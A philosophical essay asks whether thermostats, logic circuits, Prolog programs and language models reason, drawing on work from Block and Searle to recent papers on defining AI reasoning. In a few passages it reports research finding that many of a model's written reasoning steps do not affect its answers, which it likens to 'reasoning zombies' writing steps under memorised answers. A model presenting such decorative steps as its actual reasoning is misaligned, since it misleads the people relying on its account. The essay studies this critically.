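So a critic who denies that the nightlight reasons, on the grounds that it is a fixed mapping, may have to deny that the juror reasons too. The critic can avoid this only by defining "fixed" more narrowly or by saying what makes a mapping too simple.

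Perhaps a device with no memory is too simple to reason. That rule excludes both nightlights but not the thermostat, which uses its memory only to avoid switching on and off rapidly. The rule also separates devices that seem to belong together. The 317-gate circuit has no memory and the five-gate adder does, but both produce the same carries in the same order. The circuit has a separate set of gates for each column, while the adder reuses one set. Whenever a task has a maximum length, an engineer can replace memory with extra copies of the gates.

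Learning is unlikely to be a requirement for reasoning, for a different reason. People with severe amnesia may form no lasting new memories and still follow an argument. Block mentions learning as part of what his machine may lack, but it seems to bear more on how someone acquired a method than on whether they are using it now. Requiring learning would also exclude Jevons's logic piano but include the thermostat that adjusts its head start.

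Levesque's generality is a better criterion because it separates the pamphlet from the enormous book. But a circuit that could add only two-digit binary numbers would still carry from one column to the next, even if nobody could extend it. Very simple devices can also have some generality, since an ordinary thermostat can respond to a sequence of readings of any length.

The remaining suggestion is that a device is too simple if none of its steps depends on an earlier result. The adder passes this test and the table of sums fails, as they should. Block's machine also passes, though it should not, because where it can go next in the tree depends on where it has already been. But it shares nothing between conversations. McDermott notes that if a judge gives his name as Pradeep and later asks the machine to repeat it, the tree needs a whole branch for Pradeep and another for Michio, although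 the two are identical apart from the name. In the adder, a single carry is used in an immense number of different sums, which is how 317 gates can replace a table of 10^38 rows.

A better requirement is that the device's later steps use results that many different inputs have in common. Even this may not be enough for reasoning about a given subject. Block imagines a computer that predicts what you will type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It would share results between inputs on a huge scale, and if you were writing philosophy, it would type the same words. Block thinks it would be calculating the paths of particles, not doing philosophy.

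The plain nightlight fails the requirement because its only gate has no earlier result to use. The motion nightlight barely passes, since its AND gate uses a "dark" signal that is the same whether or not anything moves. The thermostat also passes. Many different sequences of readings lead to its heating state, and that state determines what it does between 19 and 21 degrees. A critic who wants to exclude both the motion nightlight and the thermostat must either say how many such steps reasoning takes or find something wrong with the steps themselves.

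## Prolog and inference from stored sentences

The motion nightlight's rule connecting darkness, movement and the lamp exists only as wiring, but in a Prolog program the same rule is a line of text that the computer can store, match against other lines and delete. A Prolog program is therefore the most promising candidate for a reasoner among the four devices.

### How Prolog answers a query

A Prolog program is a list of clauses. Each clause is either a fact, such as `dark(hall)`, or a rule, with a conclusion to the left of the sign `:-` ("if") and conditions to the right. This program covers the lamps in several rooms of a house:

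```
lamp_on(Room) :- dark(Room), movement(Room).
dark(hall).
dark(cellar).
movement(cellar).
```

The comma between the conditions means "and". `Room` is a variable because it begins with a capital letter, so the rule applies to any room.

Prolog works backwards from a query. It goes down the list of clauses until it finds one whose left side matches the query, filling in variables where necessary. A matching fact proves the query. A matching rule replaces the query with the rule's conditions, which Prolog then tries to prove in the same way, from left to right. If no clause matches, Prolog backtracks, which means it returns to the last point where another clause might have matched, clears the variables it has filled in since, and tries that clause instead.

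Suppose someone types `lamp_on(Which)` to ask which lamp should be on.

| Step | Goal | What Prolog does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `lamp_on(Which)` | matches the rule, so it now has to prove `dark(Room)` and `movement(Room)` |
| 2 | `dark(Room)` | matches `dark(hall)`, so Room is the hall |
| 3 | `movement(hall)` | finds no match, which is a dead end |
| 4 | `dark(Room)` | goes back, forgets the hall and matches `dark(cellar)` |
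| 5 | `movement(cellar)` | matches the fact |
| 6 | none left | answers that Which = cellar |

If the query had been `lamp_on(hall)`, Prolog would have run out of clauses at the dead end and answered no. It would only have failed to find a proof, but Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false. The condition `\+ movement(hall)`, meaning "not movement in the hall", therefore succeeds whenever `movement(hall)` fails. People read train timetables the same way, concluding that there is no train at 3 a.m. because none is listed. This reasoning goes wrong when the record is incomplete, for instance because the hall's movement sensor has a flat battery.

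Keith Clark gave the practice a logical justification in 1978 (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, 2022). He read the clauses about a subject as covering every case, so that "if" becomes "if and only if".

### The same rule as a gate

For a single room, the rule is `lamp_on :- dark, movement`. A programmer can store both facts, either one alone, or neither, which gives the four rows of the motion nightlight's table. The query `lamp_on` succeeds only when both facts are stored, which is also the only case where the AND gate outputs 1.

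The match depends on Clark's reading. On its own, "the lamp is on if it is dark and something moves" determines the lamp's state in only one row of the truth table, because the lamp might also come on for some other reason. The gate and Prolog both determine it in all four rows, but Prolog does so only because it treats a statement as false when it can't prove it.

The clause and the gate both pass from inputs to an output by a logical rule, but they differ in what has to change when somebody wants a different rule or wants to ask about something else. To make the lamp respond to either darkness or movement, an engineer has to replace the AND gate with an OR gate. A programmer deletes one clause and stores two others, and Prolog's procedure for finding proofs stays the same. The same procedure would work if the clauses were about family trees. A running program can also add and remove clauses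 itself, with the commands assert and retract.

Prolog can also answer queries that nobody planned for. The house program has no rule about rooms that are dark and still, but the query `dark(R), \+ movement(R)` finds the hall. Körner and colleagues propose testing whether a system counts as Prolog with a two-clause program that joins two lists. The same two clauses can also take the joined list [1, 2] and find all three ways of splitting it. An AND gate, by contrast, does not work backward from a lamp that is off to list the three combinations of inputs that would leave it off.

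### Two programs about colours

Brachman and Levesque, in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a textbook from 2004, compare two Prolog programs that report the colours of things. In a slightly simplified form, one of them stores a reply for each thing:

```
answer(snow)  :- !, write(white).
answer(grass) :- !, write(green).
answer(sky)   :- !, write(yellow).
answer(_)     :- write('beats me').
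```

The underscore matches anything, and the exclamation mark stops Prolog from going on to later clauses. The other program stores facts about colours and a rule for using them:

```
answer(Thing) :- colour(Thing, C), !, write(C).
answer(_)     :- write('beats me').
colour(snow, white).
colour(sky, yellow).
colour(Thing, C) :- made_of(Thing, Stuff), colour(Stuff, C).
colour(vegetation, green).
made_of(grass, vegetation).
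```

Both the reply program and the fact program print "white" for snow, "green" for grass, "yellow" for the sky (wrong in both) and "beats me" for coal. They differ on vegetation, for which the reply program prints "beats me" and the fact program prints "green", although Brachman and Levesque call their behaviour identical. One more line in the reply program would remove that difference, and a programmer could add lines to cover any fixed list of questions.

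The fact program has no clause that gives the colour of grass, so Prolog uses the rule to find that grass consists of vegetation, and then looks for the colour of vegetation. Because the rule comes before the fact that vegetation is green, Prolog first tries to find out what vegetation consists of. It finds no answer, so it backtracks and finds green.

Brachman and Levesque think that only the fact program contains anything like a belief that snow is white. The nearest thing in the reply program is an instruction to print a word, which is at most a belief about what to print. Storing the fact separately has practical benefits too. If someone corrects the colour of the sky, every routine that uses colours changes with it. The query `colour(X, green)` finds grass and then vegetation, which the reply program can't do. The fact program prints "green" for grass because grass is vegetation and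 vegetation is green. This explanation is causal, since deleting either clause would change the answer.

The reply program is faster, though, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human experts are more like it. In his view, a chess novice has to work out what to do, while a master just sees it. Brachman and Levesque suspect that stored facts are worth using, despite being slower, when the tasks are open-ended. For example, someone who reads that about half of Peru's population lives in the Andes can't know in advance how they will use that fact.

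### The knowledge representation hypothesis

The two colour programs illustrate an assumption that Smith (1982) found throughout AI research and stated in his doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*. He called it the knowledge representation hypothesis. It holds that any mechanical process that is intelligent will have parts that meet two conditions:

- Outside observers naturally read the parts as a statement of what the process knows.
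- The parts help to cause the behaviour that shows this knowledge, and they do so through their form, whatever anyone takes them to mean.

The clause `colour(snow, white)` meets both conditions. We read it as the claim that snow is white, and if someone deletes it, the program stops printing "white" for snow. Deleting the snow line from the reply program has the same effect, so the second condition doesn't distinguish the two programs. They differ on the first, because we don't naturally read "for snow, print white" as a claim about snow.

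The motion nightlight's "dark" signal arguably also meets both conditions. We read it as "it is dark", and its voltage helps to turn on the lamp. But no part of the nightlight stands for the rule, which exists only in how the parts connect. Prolog stores the rule about the lamp as a sentence, but the procedure it uses to apply rules is not one of the program's sentences. This is McCarthy's distinction between using modus ponens and believing it.

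Building on this picture, Brachman and Levesque define reasoning as the "formal manipulation" of symbols that stand for what someone believes to produce symbols that stand for further beliefs. They compare it to binary addition. A person or machine can turn 1011 and 10 into 1101 by following rules about the shapes 0 and 1. The original numerals stand for 11 and 2, so the result stands for their sum, 13. In the same way, "John loves Mary" and "Mary is coming to the party" can yield "Someone John loves is coming to the party". Brachman and Levesque credit the idea to Leibniz, but *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) attributes it to Hobbes, who wrote earlier that reasoning "is but reckoning".

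This definition is strict because it requires symbols that stand for beliefs, and it also requires new conclusions. Suppose a hospital's computer has stored that a patient is allergic to one drug, and that anyone allergic to that drug is allergic to a second. Retrieving these facts will not produce the belief that the second drug is dangerous for this patient, so the computer has to reach it by reasoning.

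A system of this kind can also respond to what people tell it. In an example Brachman and Levesque take from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, people normally leave a building when the fire alarm rings, unless they believe it is a test. But they blink at an object coming towards their eyes even if they are sure it won't hit them. The nightlight with a sock over its sensor is like the blink, because telling it about the sock changes nothing. A programmer could write a Prolog rule that a room is dark if its sensor detects no light and nobody has covered the sensor. Once the owner stores the fact that a sock covers the sensor, Prolog no longer concludes that the room is dark.

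Harman described reasoning as a way of changing one's view, and here a conclusion does disappear when new information arrives. But the programmer foresaw the exception, and the next query returns a different result without Prolog detecting a conflict and giving up a premise.

Smith himself did not accept the hypothesis. He saw no reason to believe that knowing has to work this way, and he doubted that anyone could build such a knower.

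### Sound steps

The best reason to say the fact program reasons is that it reaches its conclusion from premises by logically sound steps. Anything Prolog derives from true clauses is also true, leaving aside its treatment of "not".

Haugeland explains how a machine can do this without a little person inside who understands the sentences. A formal system is like a game, with pieces, a starting position and permitted moves. The pieces in logic have meanings, unlike the pegs in peg solitaire, and logicians have chosen moves that never lead from truths to a falsehood. So if you "take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". Haugeland calls a machine that plays such a game automatically a semantic engine, a term he takes from Dennett. In Prolog, the clauses give the starting position and each proof step is a move.

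Soundness can't define reasoning, though. A valid syllogism in a book is sound in this sense, but the book isn't reasoning, and people often reason unsoundly. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird may sensibly conclude that Tweety flies, although Tweety could be an ostrich. In *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop volume edited by Nerode and Liu (2024), the logician Yuri Gurevich adds that people don't always reason to find the truth, since a demagogue may be reasoning about how to persuade a crowd.

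Unlike the book, the fact program has a process that uses the premises. It finds that grass is vegetation and uses this to find the colour of grass. If someone added that moss is vegetation, the program would use the same fact about vegetation to find the colour of moss. The program therefore meets the requirement that later steps use results that many different inputs share.

Computer scientists use the word "reasoning" freely here. Levesque describes his own research as partly about "automated reasoning", and Nerode and Liu's preface discusses Prolog under the heading of "logical reasoning systems". *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) calls Prolog a "symbolic reasoning engine". This shows that specialists find the word useful, which would have counted for a lot with Peirce, but not that they mean what a philosopher means by it, since they also speak of a computer's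 memory without supposing that it remembers as a person does.

### The Chinese room with clauses

Searle's Chinese room argument applies directly to Prolog programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle thinks a good way to test a theory of mind is to imagine doing what it says is enough for understanding. Anyone can do this with the house program by replacing its words with nonsense:

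```
blick(R) :- dax(R), fep(R).
dax(mib).
dax(zot).
fep(zot).
```

Given the query `blick(Which)`, a person with a pencil will try mib, get stuck, go back and arrive at zot. They will have done everything Prolog did without finding out that the program was about lamps. Smith makes the same point about the part of a computer that runs a program, which handles symbols but is "blind to the fact of their being representations". The critic concludes that "dark" has derived meaning, which the programmer supplied.

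A person can reason with words without knowing what they mean. Someone who learns that if something is both a dax and a fep then it is a blick, and that zot is both, can infer that zot is a blick. The critic can answer that this person at least understands "if" and "and", whereas Prolog processes the sign `:-` only as a shape. This is a better objection than the one about lamps and darkness, but the critic must then explain what understanding "if" involves beyond moving from the conditions to the conclusion in the right cases.

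Haugeland also gives a reason to doubt that a system's symbols can mean whatever its programmer likes. An interpretation that makes sense of everything the system produces is rare. He imagines a machine that prints strings made from fifteen familiar symbols, such as `= 5 = 1 ÷`. The symbols' usual meanings can be reassigned among them in more than a trillion ways. Under one reassignment, that string means 9 ÷ 9 = 8. Under another, it means 1 + 1 = 2, and the machine's other five strings are also true.

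This doesn't help the house program much, because the program is so short. Its clauses could equally well be about dishes that are ready to serve when somebody has cooked and seasoned them. A much longer program would fit fewer subjects, but a critic could still say that its meaning comes from whoever interprets it. Haugeland replies that a book does nothing with its sentences, while a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them in response to evidence. The opinions would then seem to be the robot's own. A Prolog program connected to sensors and lamps would act on its sentences, but it would not ordinarily defend them.

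### Rules that nobody has checked

Another objection is that Prolog does not evaluate its rules. The fact program will keep reporting that the sky is yellow until somebody corrects it. If a programmer adds that snow is black, Prolog will return white and then black as answers to `colour(snow, C)`, without flagging the conflict. Haugeland counts a tendency to find and remove such incompatibilities as part of being rational. Even Jevons's logic piano does slightly better, because combinations disappear from its face when the premises conflict.

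Nor does Prolog ordinarily notice when a proof is getting nowhere. Suppose a programmer stores these clauses:

```
adjoins(X, Y) :- adjoins(Y, X).
adjoins(hall, cellar).
```

Both clauses may be true, but to prove that the hall adjoins the cellar, Prolog uses the rule and tries to prove that the cellar adjoins the hall. To prove that, it uses the rule again, which brings it back to the original question, and it keeps looping until it runs out of memory or somebody stops it. It never reaches the fact on the next line. If the clauses were in the opposite order, it would answer at once.

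Some of this is easy to fix. A programmer can write a rule that finds anything with two different colours, and a command that removes one of the colours. Prolog can also handle clauses as data, so one Prolog program can inspect another, or itself. Smith's thesis went further with 3-LISP, a version of the programming language LISP in which a program can examine and alter a description of its own running state. The program can then do the same to the process doing the examining, and so on to any depth. Smith did not think that a program could inspect its stored sentences just because it consists of them.

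A program that checks its rules could check them badly, and so could a person. Reasoning also doesn't seem to require good rules. Someone who thinks that spiders are insects, and knows that insects have six legs, may conclude that spiders have six legs. She has reasoned from a false premise that she never examined. A critic who wants to exclude the fact program on this ground has to argue that she could have examined the premise, and that this ability matters even when she doesn't use it.

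### Which program?

The claim that "Prolog reasons" is incomplete because Prolog is a language, and people can write very different programs in it. A program containing only the fact `dark(hall)` answers yes to the query `dark(hall)` by matching the two expressions, so it is a look-up table with one row. The reply program for colours does little more.

At the other extreme, Prolog is a universal language, which means that with enough memory a Prolog program can imitate any other computer. A programmer could use it to write the thermostat, a small version of Block's conversation machine, or a program that finds mathematical proofs. Haugeland points out that one physical object can be several machines at once, each imitating the next. A laptop running a Prolog program that imitates a thermostat is a laptop, a Prolog machine and a thermostat, and it may reason under one of these descriptions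 but not another. Anyone who claims that Prolog does or doesn't reason therefore has to specify which program they mean.

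## Reasoning defined as rule application or as search

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have revived the question of which programs reason. Two groups of computer scientists have proposed definitions formal enough to apply to much simpler devices. The thermostat reasons under one definition but apparently not under the other.

### Applying rules exactly

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, don't try to settle whether language models reason. They want researchers to say what they mean by the word before measuring it. They describe reasoning as a series of states, each with three parts:

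- B, the current beliefs, which is information that the process produced at earlier steps or started with;
- E, the evidence, which is information from outside;
- R, the rules, which are functions.

At each step, some rule r in R produces the new beliefs:

new B = r(old B, new E)

A further rule, called a meta rule, may then change R or leave it alone. The process is reasoning if every belief after the initial ones comes from a rule in this way. The rule must also operate exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". Lawrence and Maasch call such a step valid even if the rule is silly, and sound if the beliefs, evidence and rules are also true.

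A thermostat fits the definition, though it isn't among their examples. B is "heating" or "idle", E is the temperature range, and R contains the thermostat's transition table and a meta rule that never changes anything. If B is "idle" and the new reading is 18, the table changes B to "heating". The formula is a state machine's next-state rule written with different letters, so every state machine that works properly meets the definition.

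Lawrence and Maasch require only that beliefs be information generated inside the process. They don't require a belief to be about anything, so "heating" can count as a belief whether or not the thermostat's states have original meaning. This may seem generous, and even McCarthy didn't count "heating" among the thermostat's beliefs.

Lawrence and Maasch's definition is less clear about the nightlights. A rule may ignore the old beliefs, so a NOT gate fits the formula. But they also infer from the definition that reasoning requires memory, and a nightlight stores nothing from one moment to the next.

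Lawrence and Maasch (2026) also give an informal definition in *What is AI reasoning?* that looks stricter. It describes reasoning as "selecting and applying sequences of rules", and a reasoner as a goal-oriented decision-maker. But the full paper puts the selection of rules outside the reasoning process, along with the goal and the rule for stopping. The selector can be hard-coded or choose at random. One of the paper's examples is a Turing machine, an idealised computer, with a fixed table in which exactly one rule applies to any state. A thermostat also has only one row of its table that applies at any time, so this doesn't stop it from meeting the definition.

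The goal requirement applies to the reasoner, so even if the thermostat has no goal, it can reason without being a reasoner. Lawrence and Maasch call rules "learnable", but they also allow rules that are fixed or that somebody else imposes, so the thermostat doesn't need to have learned its rules. Only the word "principled" might still exclude it. Their informal definition applies that word to changes of belief, but their formal definition omits it.

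They accept that the definition is this broad, and conclude that even a program that answers "4" to every question meets it "vacuously". They think that meeting the definition doesn't mean much by itself, and that a useful reasoner needs other qualities, such as true premises when the task calls for them.

### Reasoning zombies

Lawrence and Maasch worry about "reasoning zombies", systems that talk like reasoners but don't reach their conclusions by applying rules. An example would be a chatbot that writes out a long division under an answer it has memorised. The name comes from the philosophers' zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. A reasoning zombie lacks the mechanism of reasoning, whether or not it is conscious. Lawrence and Maasch think that imperfect reasoning zombies already exist, but that one that always behaves like a true reasoner is purely theoretical.

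A problem with this definition is that any function can be a rule. A system that retrieves memorised answers applies the rule "find the question and return the answer beside it". Block's machine, which stores an hour of conversation, would do this without error, so it meets the definition even though it looks like an ideal zombie. Another program tallies how often each word follows another, then extends a text with the most likely next word. Lawrence and Maasch count this as valid reasoning too. If that program reasons, it is hard to see why a language model would not, since the computer running the model also applies a function exactly.

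The best way to save the definition of reasoning as rule application is to name the rules in advance. A chatbot can then be a zombie at long division, because its answers don't come from the rules of long division, even though it exactly applies some other rule. Lawrence and Maasch's checklist suggests this approach, since it has researchers specify the rules for each problem. But then we can't answer whether a system reasons until somebody specifies which rules count.

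It is also strange to require exactness of people. An accountant who forgets a carry in one sum out of fifty applies the rule for carrying only most of the time, whereas a working thermostat always applies its rule. Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about human reasoning, but if their definition did cover the accountant, the step with the forgotten carry would not count as reasoning at all, not even bad reasoning.

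### Searching for an answer

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search. It starts from an input x and passes through a series of intermediate states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

The system chooses each function f based on the state it has just reached. It also applies a test, H(x, s), for whether it has reached the goal, and stops at the first state that passes. A fixed sequence such as "apply f₂, then f₁, then f₃" is therefore not a search, however long it is, because neither its steps nor its stopping point depend on the states it reaches.

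Nwadike and colleagues want to separate reasoning from quicker ways of getting an answer right. One test question asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and a reader can pick the option "populated areas" by word association alone. Nwadike and colleagues find the same contrast in John Locke, who held that the mind sees some connections at once, such as that white is not black. When the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it has to search for other ideas that connect them, and Locke calls only this search reasoning.

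Their examples of search include looking for a file on a computer or an object in a video game. Applying the definition to household devices takes some interpretation, but the nightlights clearly fail it. In the motion nightlight, the signals go through the same two gates whatever their values. The 317-gate adder also fails because, although its later steps use earlier results, it uses every gate for every sum.

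The thermostat makes one transition for each reading and then waits for the next. It has no alternatives to choose from and no way to test whether it has finished, so it fails too. The Prolog program about lamps passes because it tries the cellar when it can't prove that anything is moving in the hall, and it stops when it has nothing left to prove.

Euclid's algorithm is harder to classify. It finds the largest number that divides two others by dividing the larger by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 0. The last divisor is the answer. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6 after three divisions. For 55 and 34, the remainders are 21, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1 after eight divisions.

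The stopping point therefore depends on intermediate results. The next step does too if we describe the steps as "divide by 12" and "divide by 6", since the remainders determine which comes next. It doesn't if we describe every step as "divide the last divisor by the last remainder". The formula allows both descriptions, although the word "search" suggests that there should be alternatives, and Euclid's algorithm never has any.

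If repeating one step is enough for Euclid's algorithm to count as reasoning, a thermostat might count too when we consider a whole evening's heating instead of a single reading. The heater keeps running until the room is above 21 degrees, and the temperatures along the way determine how long that takes. Nwadike and colleagues could not easily object that these intermediate states are in the room rather than in the thermostat, because the reasoning they most want to study also takes place outside the model, in text that it writes and then reads back.

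A stricter reading, which requires real alternatives, excludes both Euclid and the thermostat. It also excludes the juror who goes straight from "the witness was in Leeds" to "the witness was not in Hull", and a student who checks a printed proof line by line. Most philosophers would call the juror's step an inference and count it as the smallest piece of reasoning there is. The strict reading fits what Locke said, but excluding the juror and the student is a serious drawback if the aim is to exclude a thermostat.

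| Device | Applies rules exactly? | Searches? |
|---|---|---|
| Nightlights | yes, unless reasoning needs memory | no |
| Thermostat | yes | no, taking one reading at a time |
| Euclid's algorithm | yes | only if repeating one step counts |
| Prolog program about lamps | yes | yes |

Lawrence and Maasch reject the view that reasoning is search. Their counterexample is a hard-coded algorithm, which by their definition reasons without searching. That will persuade only people who already agree that such an algorithm reasons. They make a stronger case by quoting the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who observed in 1983 that the same theorem-proving program can be seen as searching or as reasoning. Calling it search emphasizes how the program discovers a proof, while calling it reasoning emphasizes whether the proof's steps follow. This distinction suits Prolog well but is less helpful for the thermostat,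 which doesn't discover anything.

### One pass through a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. Each layer works on all the tokens in parallel. This makes the usual design, the transformer, quick to train on modern hardware, but limits what it can do in a single pass.

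Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a circuit of constant depth can do the work of a pass. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The motion nightlight has a depth of two, a NOT gate followed by an AND gate. The 317-gate adder has a depth of 127, because a carry may have to travel through every column, and the same design would be deeper for longer numbers. (Gates with many inputs make a much shallower adder possible.)

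The circuits in the proof consist of threshold gates, which check whether at least, or at most, a certain number of their inputs are 1. An AND gate with two inputs is a threshold gate that needs at least two 1s, and an OR gate needs at least one. The circuit may have more gates for longer texts, but it doesn't get deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the number of bits of arithmetic precision grows only as the logarithm of the text's length.

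So a single pass is closer to the motion nightlight than to the Prolog program, although it is vastly larger. If some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, no such circuit can run every state machine on inputs of any length. A machine that tracks the order of five cups while somebody keeps swapping them is difficult, but the thermostat isn't, because its state depends only on the latest reading outside the 19-to-21 range. A single pass also can't determine, for any list of Prolog-style rules without variables, whether a query follows from them.

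These limits apply only to exact solutions for long enough inputs, so a model may solve short cases in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal also exclude models that use their own earlier output, as a chatbot does when it works through a problem in writing.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text can serve as memory. A model imitating the thermostat could write one word per reading, "idle" or "heating", and each pass would then need only the last word and the next reading. The benefit depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of length n.

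| Written steps | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| none | only what shallow threshold circuits can do |
| about log n | at most slightly more, with no known problem where it helps |
| about n | running any state machine |
| any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

The last two rows hold for a slightly idealised transformer with suitable settings, which training may not find. Still, these results show why Nwadike and colleagues deny that a single pass is reasoning in their sense but allow that a model may reason by writing out steps. They add that the number of steps must not be fixed in advance, since a model that always writes five can't keep searching when a problem needs six.

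The written steps also have to affect the answer. Weiyan Shi and others at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of models' "thinking steps" on maths questions had hardly any effect on the answer, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing for this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. Steps that fail the test are like long division written out under an answer already memorised. But up to 70% of the steps in Shi's work did have an effect, so written steps shouldn't all be dismissed.

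### Whether to use the word for language models

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would stop using the word "reasoning" for what language models do. He finds that most definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. A language model instead gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Training fits these probabilities to a large body of writing but doesn't force the model to obey logic.

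Højer proposes two ways to measure how far a model falls short of perfect logic. The first is how much its predictions change when someone rewords a problem without changing its logic. The second is how far the model is from certainty about a conclusion that follows by a rule such as modus ponens. Both measures would be zero for a perfectly logical system. He prefers to call what models do "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from data rather than drawing a conclusion from premises.

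He argues partly that a language model has finitely many possible inputs, and that each input fixes the probabilities of what comes next. Every actual computer is limited in much the same way, including one running Prolog, so this can't disqualify a language model from reasoning. A better reason to disqualify it is that nothing guarantees its logical consistency, but people lack that guarantee too. Many patients feel differently about an operation that 90% survive and one that 10% die from, though the risk is the same. If reasoning required both of Højer's numbers to be zero, Prolog would come closer to qualifying than those patients.

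In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend using the word "reasoning" for models trained to write out their steps. These models can try an approach, detect an error in what they have written and start again. Unlike a parrot, such a model gets new information from its own output. They conclude that many kinds of reasoning don't require understanding, but they don't think the models reason just as people do. The models have no experience of the world and little common sense, so their reasoning is brittle and may fail on a case that only looks like a familiar one.

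Simulating reasoning may amount to reasoning, just as simulating addition produces the sum, even though simulating a storm gets nobody wet. The weak point in their title is that a model learns to imitate what people write when they reason, and the writing is not the whole process. Whether the model has also learned the process depends on whether its written steps lead to its answers, so the title is true of some outputs and not of others.

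An older argument against the models relied on their mistakes. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) defined reasoning as making arguments and, more importantly, justifying them. On this definition, a reasoner has to derive the right answer "for the right reasons". He gave 21 problems to GPT-4, then the leading model, and reported that it solved none of them and that its explanations were worse than its answers. He concluded that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning", but he limited this conclusion to that model and said that testing would have to show whether a later one could do better.

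### The Riemann hypothesis

Later models have done far better. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. Two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day.

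The proof shows that language models can contribute to a long and difficult argument. It also meets much of Arkoudas's demand for justification, since a computer has checked every step. But Lean checks the finished proof, and the result would have been the same if Claude's suggestion had been a lucky guess. Højer could accept all 17 million lines and still call the suggestion statistical inference. He would then have to admit that statistical inference can supply a crucial idea in a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years, which makes it harder to say what the word "reasoning" would add.

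Different parts of the work count as reasoning under the two definitions. Lean's checking is the clearest case of exact rule application, but it involves little of the searching that Nwadike and colleagues look for. Finding the proof was a search, but nobody has shown that Claude made its suggestion by exactly applying any rule of mathematics.

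## Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) argues that one thought can directly cause another without any inference. In his example, whenever a gloomy man thinks "I am having so much fun", he then thinks "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". He doesn't conclude from his own fun that other people suffer. Yet under Lawrence and Maasch's definition he seems to be reasoning, because the second thought always follows the first and any function can be a rule.

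Someone else wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and concludes that the streets are wet, because she knows that rain makes them wet. Her second thought may come as quickly as the gloomy man's, but she has made an inference.

Boghossian explains the difference with the Taking Condition, which he adapts from the logician Gottlob Frege. To infer, a thinker must do two things:

- take the premises to support the conclusion;
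- draw the conclusion because of that.

The premises may be false, and the thinker may be wrong about what they support, since bad reasoning is still reasoning.

Boghossian (2019) argues for the condition by elimination in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*. The example of the gloomy man shows that causation is not enough. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith adds that the step must depend on what the thoughts are about, but the gloomy man's step meets that requirement too. Shea agrees that the step depends on content in both kinds of case and looks for a further requirement. That requirement can't be that the premises actually support the conclusion, because people can reason badly. Boghossian thinks the remaining candidate is that the woman takes the rain to support her conclusion, while the man doesn't take his fun to support anything.

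He also thinks the condition explains several other facts about inference. We hold people responsible for how they reason, but not for the associations that occur to them. A mathematician would be upset to learn that her argument made its conclusion only probable, while a scientist might not mind, and the difference seems to depend on what each took the premises to show. Nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them, because ordinary people can't see that the axioms support it without the long proof.

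Boghossian grants that a creature could be hard-wired to go from the axioms to Fermat's theorem. But he argues that wiring can connect anything to anything, and the creature doesn't have to approve the connection. The same applies to the motion nightlight, since an electrician could have connected its sensors to a doorbell instead of the light, and nothing in the device would have detected a mistake.

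The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that robots don't reason, because they have no attitudes about how propositions are related. On his view, they can't ask themselves whether two claims are consistent and let the answer guide what they believe. That seems right about the nightlight, but a Prolog program can contain clauses about other clauses. Whether such a program could take premises to support a conclusion depends on what it means to take them that way.

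### Carroll's regress

Taking might be a belief that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895) shows what goes wrong if this belief is a further premise. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a small piece of geometry:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

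The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not yet that Z follows from them. So Achilles asks it to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C as soon as he writes it down, but says it must also accept D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Accepting D leads to E in the same way, and so on. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps and is no closer to getting the Tortoise to accept Z.

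However many premises Achilles adds, somebody still has to go from the premises to the conclusion. The same is true in Prolog. A programmer can make a program look for a clause stating that the premises support a conclusion before it accepts that conclusion. Prolog finds this clause with its ordinary matching procedure, and no clause states that the procedure is acceptable. If the programmer adds one, Prolog has to use the same procedure to find it.

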